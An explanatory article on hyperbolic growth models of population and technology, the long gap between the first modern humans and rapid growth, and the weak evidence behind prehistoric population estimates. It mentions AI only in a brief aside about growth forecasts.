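# Hyperbolic growth and the long slow start of human history

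## The long gap between modern humans and rapid growth

The human lag is the gap between the appearance of anatomically modern humans (people whose skeletons broadly match those of people today) and the start of fast growth in population and technology. It lasted close to 300,000 years. For nearly all of that time, humans lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers and, by the usual estimates, never numbered more than a few million. Farming began within the last 12,000 years, and factories appeared within the last 250.

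In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, a talk for the human-origins centre CARTA, Colin Renfrew asked why villages, towns and cities are only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. Archaeologists call this puzzle the sapient paradox. Economists have mostly focused on the last part of this gap. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave its 2025 economics prize to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their work on innovation and growth. GDN Online, in *Trio win Nobel economics prize for work on 'creative destruction'* (2025), quoted the Academy as saying, "Economic stagnation, not growth, has been the norm for most of human history."

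### From the first fossils to the first factories

The oldest fossils assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud, a site in Morocco. Hublin, Ben-Ncer, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, put their age at 315,000 years, give or take 34,000. Some scientists suspect that the bones belong to a population that lived before our species emerged, as Science News reported in *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils come from northern Africa, studies claim*. The next oldest candidates come from Omo-Kibish in Ethiopia, where they lay beneath a layer of volcanic ash. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* traces that ash to one large eruption, which gives the bones a minimum age of 233,000 years, give or take 22,000. Even without the Moroccan fossils, the gap between the first modern humans and rapid growth is more than 200,000 years.

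The body also became modern gradually. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, the Jebel Irhoud people had faces much like ours and brains of modern volume, but their braincases were elongated rather than round. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* reports that today's range of brain shapes appeared between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. It is uncertain whether the change in shape affected how people thought; the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, in *The first of our kind* (2017), said only that it "possibly" did.

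Signs of symbolic behaviour long remained sparse. Renfrew's short list includes a piece of ochre cut with a grid and some shell beads, both from Blombos in South Africa about 70,000 years ago, followed by the cave art of France and Spain from 35,000 to 15,000 years ago. Change then came faster. According to Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), at least seven hunter-gatherer populations with no known contact invented farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, in places as far apart as the Fertile Crescent, China, the Andes and Mexico. An article in The Conversation, *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation*, dates the first civilisations to 6,400 years ago.

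Lasting growth in living standards took longer still. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, describes every society before about 1800 as stagnant. Short bursts of growth occurred, but war, epidemics or natural disasters wiped out the gains within a few generations. Britain was the first country to sustain growth. Farming takes up only the last 4% of the 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, and industry less than 0.1%.

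World population follows the same course. Most later work on the subject reuses the population series that the economist Michael Kremer assembled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It starts with 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, who were *Homo erectus*, an earlier toolmaking species. It then gives 1 million in 300,000 BC, 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 3 billion in 1960. The early figures are rough guesses. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the numbers from a million or more years ago "especially conjectural" and begins his own series at 10,000 BC.

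### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow. Its doubling time stays the same, and can be a week or a hundred thousand years. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme form of superexponential growth in which the percentage growth rate rises as a positive power of the level reached. That power is called the scale exponent, B. When B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on the level, and growth is exponential. When B is 1, the rate is proportional to the level, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate and takes half as long to double. In the table, the first doubling takes 1,000 years in all three patterns.

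| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (B = 0) | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no limit |
| Superexponential, not hyperbolic | 1,000 years | 500 | 333 | 250 | 200 | no limit |
| Hyperbolic (B = 1) | 1,000 years | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 2,000 years |

In the last column, the hyperbolic row shows infinity after 2,000 years because its doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite sum. That date is the finite-time singularity. No real population or economy can be infinite, so the formula must fail by then.

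The early part of this example matters more for explaining the long gap in human history. The quantity reaches its singularity after 2,000 years, but it has only doubled after 1,000. After 1,900 years it is 20 times its starting level, and all further growth happens in the final century. Plotted on a linear scale, the curve looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical, though it follows the same rule throughout.

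Kremer's figures imply that the world population's doubling time shrank roughly as follows. Between 1,000,000 and 300,000 BC the population doubled three times, about once every 233,000 years. From then until 10,000 BC a doubling took about 145,000 years on average. It took about 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about 470 years between AD 1 and 1960. At the growth rate of the 1960s it took 34 years. The series shows no growth between AD 200 and 400 and a fall in the century of the Black Death, but over the long run growth was clearly superexponential. It is harder to tell whether it was also hyperbolic. Population growth is no longer accelerating. Roodman notes that the world growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote.

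### Output, subsistence and ideas

Partly for that reason, researchers also track gross world product (GWP), the value of everything produced in the world in a year. Roodman estimates it at $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the level of 2000. His figure for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, which is Kremer's estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a bare subsistence income. GWP for the remote past is therefore the population guess converted to dollars, so it is not independent evidence.

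The multiplication is defensible because of what economists call a Malthusian equilibrium (after Thomas Malthus), in which extra output feeds extra people, so income per person stays near subsistence. Suppose a valley supports 100 foragers, and one of them learns how to soak the poison out of a bitter nut. For a while everyone eats better. More children survive, and the band grows until it reaches 120 people, when each person again has about as much to eat as before the discovery.

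Farming allowed far larger populations, but Matranga recounts that the first farmers' skeletons were shorter than those of hunter-gatherers and had more diseased joints. If better technology mostly led to more people rather than higher living standards in most of the world until about 1800, population can serve as a rough measure of technology for the whole period before then, which is how Kremer uses it.

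The nut-soaking trick is also a nonrival idea, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A digging stick is rival because two people cannot dig with it in different places at once, but the knowledge of how to make one is nonrival. Roodman borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a man who lights his candle at another's without dimming it. Kremer points out that an invention takes the same resources to develop however many people go on to use it, while a larger population contains more people who might be clever or lucky enough to invent something. A larger population may therefore produce more ideas, and in a Malthusian world more ideas lead to a larger population. The next section gives the equations for this loop.

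### Something missing, or something slow

The gap has two broad possible explanations. The missing-ingredient explanation is that humans lacked something growth requires, and growth started once they had it. The slow-start explanation is that growth was under way the whole time but was too slow for anyone to notice.

Researchers in different fields disagree about what early modern humans lacked. Some who study human evolution think it was something mental. *The mystery of language evolution* points to stone tools, which improved only sporadically and until very recently showed no sign of the continual refinement typical of people with language. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* argues that symbolic thought came as a "qualitative leap" rather than as the last small step of a gradual trend. *Expanding the causal menu* describes an old orthodoxy of this kind,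 in which modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The late rounding of the braincase gives this view some anatomical support. But a late mental change cannot be the full explanation, because even one as late as 35,000 years ago leaves more than 20,000 years in which people with fully modern minds did not farm.

Climate fits the date of farming much better. The last ice age ended shortly before farming began, and a worldwide change of climate would explain why unconnected peoples on several continents took up crops within a few thousand years of each other, after such a long time without them. But Matranga points out that people had lived in suitable climates in some regions nearer the equator for tens of thousands of years without farming, which is hard to explain under most versions of the theory. He proposes that a sharper contrast between the seasons triggered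 farming. Lean winters pushed foragers to store food, the stores tied them to one place, and settled people were well placed to discover cultivation. In his data, an extra 8°C between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,000 years earlier.

None of this would explain the rise of factories, for which economic historians look to institutions and knowledge. Many societies before Britain had scientific breakthroughs, and some grew a little as a result, but none kept growing. Mokyr attributes a crucial part of the difference to science and technology, as KUOW reported in *A Nobel Prize for explaining when technology leads to growth* (2025). It is possible that farming needed one ingredient and industry another, but then the missing-ingredient reading is several explanations, each of which has to account for a different date.

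Kremer puts population growth between 300,000 and 25,000 BC at 0.00044% a year. In a world of 1 million people, that is a gain of four or five people a year, too few for any forager to notice. By 1960 the rate was 2% and the yearly gain about 60 million. The slow-start reading needs only one mechanism to explain both periods. On this reading, the growth that came with farming and industry was part of a curve that had been steepening all along, and the early part looks like stagnation because there were few people to have ideas and few ideas to build on.

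The slow start doesn't require early humans to have been unintelligent, because some kinds of knowledge take time to accumulate. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a paper on cultural evolution, argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce techniques that no single genius could invent. Its example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make the root edible, but people can't taste small harmful doses of cyanide, so even a clever person who skipped a step would not notice the mistake while eating.

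Kremer's series has no entries between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, so his tiny growth rate for that period is an average between two guesses. Slow, steady growth would produce it, but so would 200,000 years of no growth followed by a late spurt, or a long run of local booms and extinctions. The two readings are also partly compatible. A change in climate might have determined the millennium in which farming began, while the number of people and ideas determined how quickly one invention led to the next.

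The explanation for this gap matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some people cite the gap as evidence that intelligence alone does not bring power quickly. They argue that humans had brains of modern size some 300,000 years ago but spent nearly all of the time since as foragers, so a very intelligent machine might also take a long time to change much. That conclusion would be consistent with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues on other grounds that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades. Roodman draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He writes that if the long pattern of acceleration continues, some kind of economic explosion will happen again, most plausibly through AI.

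Both sides rely on a period of prehistory about which very little is certain. To settle the dispute, the evidence would have to show whether population and technology in the long period before farming were already growing at a rate that rose with the number of people and the stock of ideas, or did not grow until something new arrived.

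## How a feedback between people and ideas produces a long slow start

Kremer turned the slow-start interpretation into a model with three assumptions, about production, births and deaths, and invention. None of them involves farming, cities, science or a change in the human brain. Together they produce a population that barely grows for hundreds of thousands of years and then shoots up.

### Three assumptions, one equation

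Output (Y) comes from technology (A), people (p) and land (T):

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra person raises output, but by less than the one before, because they all share the same land. The amount of land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1 and drops it. Dividing output by the number of people gives income per person, A · p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls as the population grows.

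The assumption about births and deaths is the Malthusian equilibrium, in which population changes until income per person is back at a fixed level, ȳ. In the simple version this happens instantly, so income always equals ȳ. Only one population size fits that income:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer generously estimates land's exponent, 1−α, at about one third. The exponent in this equation is then 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, and doubling technology supports eight times as many.

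For invention, he assumes that each person has the same chance of having a useful idea however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. If each idea also improves technology by a given percentage, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = g · p

Here g is the inventiveness of one person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives the final equation:

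(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] · p

The percentage growth rate of population is thus a constant times population, which is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1. Population would grow exponentially if technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, and would level off if technology never improved, as an animal population does when its food supply is fixed.

Kremer applies the equation to a population that shares ideas, which over long periods means most of the world. This is his reply to the objection that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain even though China and India had far more people. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians can use inventions from everywhere and have the schooling and institutions they need to use them.

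He also allows for the possibility that poor people invent less. Adding people to a country lowers income per person, which could reduce the total number of ideas. If land's exponent is one third, that would happen only if a person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. It doesn't happen over the long run in the model, because population grows only when better technology can support more people, and income per person stays the same.

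### A worked example

The same equation can be written for any scale exponent:

dp/dt = s · p^(1+B)

The constant s sets the speed, and in the simple model it equals g/(1−α). A population that starts at p₀ then follows this path:

p(t) = (p₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at the singularity. The time from the start until then is

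p₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The mathematical basis for the slow-start reading is this last expression, in which the wait is longer when the population is smaller. When B is 1, the wait is a thousand times as long for a population one thousandth the size.

Two choices are enough to draw an actual curve with B = 1. One is the date of the singularity. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to population estimates and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026, or about 2026.9, a conclusion that Kremer presumes was a joke. The other is a point on the curve, here the 3.019 billion people that his table gives for 1960. That leaves 66.9 years to the singularity, and 3.019 billion times 66.9 is about 202 billion. The whole curve is therefore

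population = 202 billion ÷ years left

The annual growth rate is simply 1 divided by the years left.

| Date | Years left | Population on the curve | Kremer's table | Curve ÷ table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 302,000 | 0.67 million | 1 million | 0.7 |
| 10,000 BC | 12,000 | 17 million | 4 million | 4.2 |
| 5000 BC | 7,000 | 29 million | 5 million | 5.7 |
| 1000 BC | 3,000 | 67 million | 50 million | 1.3 |
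| AD 1 | 2,026 | 100 million | 170 million | 0.6 |
| 1750 | 277 | 730 million | 720 million | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 67 | 3.02 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.0 (by construction) |
| 1990 | 37 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion | 1.0 |

The formula fits the table fairly well, given that it has only two adjustable numbers, both chosen from the modern end. It is within 2% of the table in 1750 and within a factor of two at AD 1. It is also close at 300,000 BC, but the table's figure for that date is a rough guess, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

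The curve fits the table poorly around the beginning of farming. It gives four times as many people as the table at 10,000 BC, and almost six times as many by 5000 BC. Between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, the population grows 25-fold on the curve but only fourfold in the table. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, it grows sixfold on the curve but more than fortyfold in the table. So if the table is roughly right, population grew more slowly before farming, and faster afterwards, than this one rule allows. The mismatch could come from bad estimates or from a real change in how quickly people turned ideas into a larger population.

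### Most of the time, few of the doublings

Because each doubling on this curve takes half as long as the one before, it takes up half of the time left before the singularity. By 10,000 BC, 96% of the time between 300,000 BC and the singularity had passed. The population on the curve doubled between four and five times in that period, and another seven and a half times by 1960.

The rate of invention starts out very low. With land's exponent at one third, the same curve implies that a million foragers improve their technology by about 0.17% every thousand years. A billion people, each no more inventive than the foragers, would improve it by that much in one year.

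How flat the early part of the curve looks depends on B, because each doubling takes a share 1 − 2^(−B) of the time left. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 32% of the remaining time. A curve with this exponent and a similar end date has about eight and a half doublings between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, where Kremer's table has two. A weaker feedback therefore explains the flatness of prehistory less well, even though growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero.

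### When ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that existing knowledge helps inventors a great deal. Someone who lives with advanced technology improves it by the same percentage as someone who starts with almost none. Kremer also considers a more general rule:

dA/dt = g · p^ψ · A^φ

Here φ measures the returns to existing ideas. The simple model has φ = 1. When φ is 0, an inventor adds the same absolute amount whatever is already known. When φ is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder, because people have found the easy ideas. The exponent ψ measures the effect of the number of people. It is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, lower if they often duplicate each other's work, and higher if they stimulate one another.

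In a Malthusian world, technology rises in step with p^(1−α). Substituting that into the general rule gives the scale exponent:

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The table shows what this means when ψ is 1 and land's exponent is one third.

| Returns to existing ideas (φ) | Scale exponent (B) | Share of the time left that each doubling uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 37% |
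| −1 | 0.33 | 21% |
| −2 | 0 | none: growth is exponential |

Growth can be hyperbolic even if new ideas get harder to find as technology improves. With φ at −1, growth still accelerates, because a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people, and the extra people more than make up for the harder search. Roodman makes a similar point about modern research, where growth in total output can accelerate while the returns to research fall.

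The formula for B also shows a weakness in the case for the feedback. A population record is enough to work out B, but not ψ and φ separately. Suppose the number of people has no effect on invention (ψ = 0) and existing ideas speed up invention very strongly (φ = 4). Then B is again 1, and population follows exactly the same curve, although the number of people plays no part in causing it.

Kremer rejects this alternative on modern evidence. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have made technological growth eight times faster, and no such acceleration occurred. He concedes that φ might have been about 4 for most of history and then dropped below 1, but he finds this implausible, since systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another. His argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about science, not on the population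 figures. Direct evidence would have to come from comparing separate populations of different sizes.

### Why the population never became infinite

The formula gives absurd results near the end of the curve, such as 224 billion people at the beginning of 2026. The growth rate it implies reaches 2.1% a year by about 1979 and keeps rising, but world population has never grown faster than 2.1% a year.

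Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly, since people can only have children so fast. While technology improves slowly, births keep up and income stays near subsistence, so the simple equation approximates the distant past well. As technology speeds up, births begin to lag behind and income per person rises. Higher income at first makes the population grow faster. Beyond some level of income, parents choose smaller families and population growth slows, a change demographers call the demographic transition.

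At that point the loop has lost one of its links, since extra output no longer turns into extra inventors. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology settles down to steady growth at ψn/(1−φ). The same research equation therefore gives hyperbolic growth when population responds to output, and ordinary exponential growth when it doesn't. (Whether AI systems that do research could restore the missing link is the subject of a later section.)

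A slow start doesn't require a singularity. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee published a model with the same two ingredients, which Kremer later built on. Roodman explains that growth rates in Lee's equations depend on the logarithms of population and technology instead of their levels. With technology held constant, a tenfold rise in population therefore adds a fixed amount to a growth rate, whereas in the simple hyperbolic model it multiplies the growth rate by ten.

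Population in Lee's model follows a double exponential, meaning its logarithm tends towards exponential growth. It can accelerate forever and still be finite at every date. In a one-variable version, the doubling times shrink much like those in the middle row of the previous section's table, and their sum has no limit. So someone can reject the infinity in hyperbolic growth as ridiculous without refuting the idea that growth was slow because it had little to build on.

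Lee and Kremer also differ over why larger populations invent more. Lee borrowed from the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objects that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent. But over most of history, income and the pace of invention rose together. In his own model, people don't need pressure to invent.

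### A world that stays stuck

So far, nothing in these equations ever gets lost. Real knowledge does disappear, for instance when the last person who knows a technique dies without teaching it. Buildings decay and soils wear out. Roodman adds such losses as a constant percentage drain, d:

dp/dt = s · p^(1+B) − d · p

There is now a threshold population of (d/s)^(1/B). Above it, growth exceeds the losses and eventually explodes, while a population below it shrinks towards zero.

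Even a small drain can delay or prevent takeoff. On the worked curve above, a population of 1 million grows by about 0.5% every thousand years, so a drain of the same size would cancel that growth. With the threshold at exactly 1 million, a population of 990,000 would never take off. A population of 1.1 million still would, but it would need about 480,000 years to reach the singularity, compared with 184,000 without the drain.

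Roodman finds the same split between explosion and stagnation in a richer model, in which output depends on technology, business capital, population and human capital (people's skills and education). Each of the four receives a share of output and loses a fixed percentage each year, from 0.1% for technology to 3% for capital. He ran the model twice, starting population at 1 and the other three factors at a single lower value. When that value was 0.03117, the economy stayed nearly flat for a very long time and then exploded around 1800. When it was 0.03107, about a third of one percent lower, the economy sank into permanent stagnation.

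Roodman chose the starting value to produce the date of 1800, and his other settings are illustrative, so the date is not a prediction. The runs do show that a model of this kind can stay almost still for ages and then take off without any outside push, or never take off at all. For most of either run, an observer inside the model would have had trouble telling which one they were in. A long flat stretch in the archaeological record is therefore weak evidence that humanity was already heading for takeoff.

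Kremer notes in a footnote that if technology decays, a small enough population could stop advancing or even die out, and he thinks this may have happened on some isolated islands. He doubts that it matters much for the world as a whole. That is reasonable if foragers everywhere shared one pool of ideas, however slowly the ideas travelled. But if they lived in many pools that rarely exchanged ideas, the size of each pool is what matters, and a pool holding a small share of a million people is much closer to the threshold than a single pool of a million.

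Bad luck has a similar effect. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, considers shocks such as a change in climate that reduces how many people the land can feed. In the simple model, a population that shrinks to an earlier size also returns to the growth rate it had then, so repeated shocks could keep it small indefinitely.

With two co-authors, Collins built a variant in which inventiveness itself evolves. A larger population has more mutations, some of which might make people more likely to come up with ideas. After a shock, the survivors keep the inventiveness the population has gained, so each recovery is faster than the last. The effect fades as the population explodes, because inventiveness raises the number of ideas per person but not the number of mutations. The variant combines the two broad explanations for the human lag,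 since population growth gradually supplies a missing ingredient. It is only a theoretical possibility, however. The model doesn't specify which trait evolved, and it has to assume that inventors had more surviving children even though their neighbours could copy their ideas.

### Is the feedback enough on its own?

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999; final version 2001), Jones tried to find out how much of the acceleration the feedback explains. He had earlier proposed the φ term in the general research equation above. The paper simulates the world from 25,000 BC, starting with 3.34 million people.

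People in the simulation divide their time between work and raising children. As wages rise, they first have more children and later fewer. Workers can produce goods or look for ideas, and society pays inventors some share of total output. Because workers go wherever the pay is better, the share of workers looking for ideas ends up equal to inventors' share of output. Jones sets φ at 0.5 and ψ at 0.75, so doubling the number of inventors raises the flow of ideas by only 68%. In a Malthusian world, those values and a land exponent of one third give a B of 0.58, close to Roodman's estimate from a quite different method.

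In one run, Jones held the inventors' share constant at half a percent and allowed no outside shocks. The simulated world had almost no growth for thousands of years, then something like an industrial revolution at about the right time. Its population was too large along the way, but the feedback alone produced the general shape.

He then solved for the inventors' share that would make the simulated population equal the actual one in each period. Where population stagnated or fell, as it did in the century of the Black Death, he set the share to zero and lowered productivity instead. This let him split the rise in the number of new ideas per year into three factors, which multiply together. The figures are relative to the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BC.

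| Period | Larger population | Earlier ideas | Rewards to inventors | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 27 | 39 |
| AD 1000–1500 | 27 | 2.3 | 17 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 38 | 2.6 | 39 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 108 | 4.2 | 245 | 110,467 |

By the twentieth century, people were producing about 110,000 times as many ideas a year as they had before farming. Population accounts for a factor of 108, earlier ideas for about 4 and rewards to inventors for 245. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where population and earlier ideas together explain slightly more than half of the rise.

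Jones has no data on what inventors earned in 5000 BC. He assumes a share of 5% for the twentieth century and works out the earlier shares from the population figures. The 245 for "rewards" therefore includes everything that the other two factors leave unexplained, and isn't a measurement of patents or property rights. Better property rights are a plausible part of it, but so are literacy, printing, schools and cheap transport. It also includes any errors in the population estimates.

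Even so, the result weakens the claim that population feedback alone is enough to explain the industrial revolution. When Jones kept the inventors' share at its nineteenth-century level, modern growth still arrived, but more than 300 years late. The feedback alone can therefore produce an industrial revolution eventually, at least with parameter values like these and without the losses that Roodman adds.

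An error of 300 years hardly matters for the human lag, since it is about a tenth of one percent of the total. The period from 5000 BC to AD 1 is a bigger problem. In the table, the flow of ideas in that period is 39 times its level before farming, and a larger population explains a factor of only 1.4. This somewhat understates the effect of population, because Jones uses its size at the start of each period and it grew enormously by the end. But the simple hyperbola errs in the same way, giving too much growth before farming and too little afterwards. Both calculations use nearly the same population series, so they don't confirm each other. In both, the series implies that something besides the number of people made growth faster after farming began.

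### Modern growth as a change of regime

The feedback can also lead to modern growth through a break instead of a smooth curve. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) developed what economists now call unified growth theory, which tries to explain stagnation and modern growth with a single model. The model adds parents' decisions about education. When technology hardly changes, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling is a waste of time. Rapid change makes parents' knowledge outdated and education worthwhile.

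In the model, technology improves faster when there are more people and when they are better educated. When the population is small, progress is so slow that parents don't educate their children. The economy then sits in a stable Malthusian state, in which income returns to its earlier level after any disturbance. But the population still grows, though very slowly, and the rate of technological progress rises with it. Eventually progress is fast enough that parents begin to educate their children, the educated children speed up progress further, and the Malthusian state ceases to exist. Population growth first rises because families can afford more children, then falls as parents choose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

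This sequence matches what happened in Europe better than the simple hyperbola does. Galor and Weil cite figures for England and Wales, where average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900, while birth rates fell sharply. The theory explains less about the 290,000 years before farming, when its economy would simply have been in the Malthusian state.

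In Galor and Weil's model, more people still produce more ideas, and population growth eventually ends the stagnation. But while the growth rate on the simple hyperbola rises in proportion to population the whole time, in this model population can grow for millennia with little visible effect, until it crosses a threshold and people begin to behave differently.

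## Where the figures for prehistoric population come from

The worked curve and Jones's simulation both depend on nearly the same population series, in which hardly any of the early figures are based on counts of people. Kremer assembled his version from three main sources. The figures before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (not the economist Jones), and most of the later ones come from the United Nations.

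### Density times area

Deevey multiplied the area he thought humans inhabited by an assumed population density. Roodman reports that for 300,000 BC he used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, or one person for every 83 square kilometres. This gives the 1 million people in Kremer's table. If the true density was twice as high, the population was about 2 million.

McEvedy and Jones also started from densities, partly those of living apes. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, they assumed that *Homo erectus*, which ate more meat than gorillas and chimpanzees, lived at about a tenth of their density. Over 68 million square kilometres of the Old World, that gave up to 1.7 million individuals. They put the population in 10,000 BC at about 4 million because they thought foraging could not feed more people than that, even after foragers had spread to every available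 region. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many people the land could support, and it depends on the same assumption of Malthusian equilibrium as Kremer's model.

Kremer's table uses Deevey's figures before 10,000 BC and McEvedy and Jones's from that date on. To avoid counting the difference between the two sources as growth, Kremer calculated the growth rate up to 10,000 BC from Deevey's figures alone. His rate of 0.0031% a year from 25,000 BC implies that Deevey had about 5.3 million people in 10,000 BC. If Kremer had used McEvedy and Jones's 4 million instead, the rate would have been 0.0012%. The growth rate just before farming therefore differs by a factor of about two and a half depending on which guess is used.

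The economist Robin Hanson called Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations" and preferred a 1984 estimate by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, which turned out to be worse. Weiss gave a population of half a million for the period between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. When Roodman checked the multiplication, he found that Weiss's assumed density of 0.28 people per square kilometre across 34.5 million square kilometres gives 9.65 million people, about 19 times the published figure. Roodman wrote to Weiss, who readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. Deevey and Weiss used the same method, but their assumed densities differ by a factor of 23. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

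### From the first farmers to the first censuses

Kremer says that the population figures before 200 BC rest on archaeological and anthropological evidence. But Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the data behind claims of hyperbolic growth, writes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's estimates between 10,000 and 400 BC seem to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

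Seven entries in Kremer's table fall in that period: 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. The population doubles between 4000 and 3000 BC, nearly doubles in each of the next two millennia, and then doubles again in 500 years. Real populations suffer famines and epidemics, so this regularity suggests that someone drew a smooth curve. These entries cover the spread of farming, where the simple hyperbola fits worst, and the poor fit may be due as much to the figures in that paragraph as to the model.

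For dates after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones could add up regional estimates that other authors had based partly on Roman and Chinese censuses. But most of the world had no censuses, and they admit that they occasionally pulled figures "out of the sky." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) goes through their atlas country by country. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones knew of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give population figures back to 400 BC. They also give figures for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, though they admit that there is "really nothing" on which to base any calculation.

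According to Guinnane, McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps in their atlas by working backwards from the first official census, giving similar countries identical growth rates, and guessing how many people a given kind of economy could feed. They assumed exactly the same percentage growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries. The guesses based on the economy are a particular problem for Kremer, who uses population as a measure of technology. If McEvedy and Jones gave a region more people because they thought it had better farming, their figures can't serve as independent evidence that better farming led to more people.

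They also expected population to follow a particular curve. In defending their world total for AD 1, about 100 million below their total for AD 1000, they wrote that it "fits better" on the exponential curve that everyone agreed described population growth. Kremer argued that this kind of bias would work against him, since filling gaps with exponential growth hides any acceleration. That is true of points filled in between two known ones. But at AD 1, the preference for a rising curve favoured a low figure, which makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

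### A consensus made by copying

Roodman notes that the many other series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. This agreement isn't very reassuring, because their authors mostly adjusted each other's numbers instead of working independently. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, traced who copied whom. Kremer and Maddison both used McEvedy and Jones, who relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier, especially some from 1948. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci took his early figures from Jean-Noël Biraben, who said that he had "neither the means nor the time" to look for new data. Biraben collected the published figures, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past.

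Even for the better-documented centuries after 1650, the consensus on world population comes largely from one man, Walter Willcox, according to *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002). Willcox particularly wanted to show that the world's population grew in the seventeenth century as a result of European expansion, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably distorted his estimates.

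The series also disagree more at some dates than Roodman's 30% suggests. The U.S. Census Bureau has compiled the published estimates, and those for AD 1 range from 170 million to 400 million. The lowest is McEvedy and Jones's, which Kremer uses.

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which supplies population maps for research on climate and land use, gives its figures error margins of ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Applied to Kremer's figures, these margins give a range of about 43 million to 298 million people for AD 1 and zero to 8 million for 10,000 BC. No probability is given for the true figure lying within the margins, so they are best treated as a rough indication of uncertainty.

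Newberry considers HYDE slightly better than the atlas, mainly because its recent figures are more reliable, but finds the two essentially identical for earlier periods. Roodman uses HYDE's error bands to give older observations less weight, but he does not use its population figures. HYDE fills in values at regular intervals between the old estimates, and a statistical model would treat those values as extra observations although they contain no new information.

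### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population without relying on this chain of guesses. More people leave more hearths, bones and seeds, so the number of dated remains from a period should give some idea of how many people were alive. Archaeologists date the remains using radiocarbon, which decays at a known rate after a plant or animal dies. They collect all the dates from a region and convert each one into a range of likely calendar years, because the amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied. They then add up the ranges to produce a curve whose height stands for the size of the population. The curve shows only relative changes, since nobody knows how many people one dated hearth represents.

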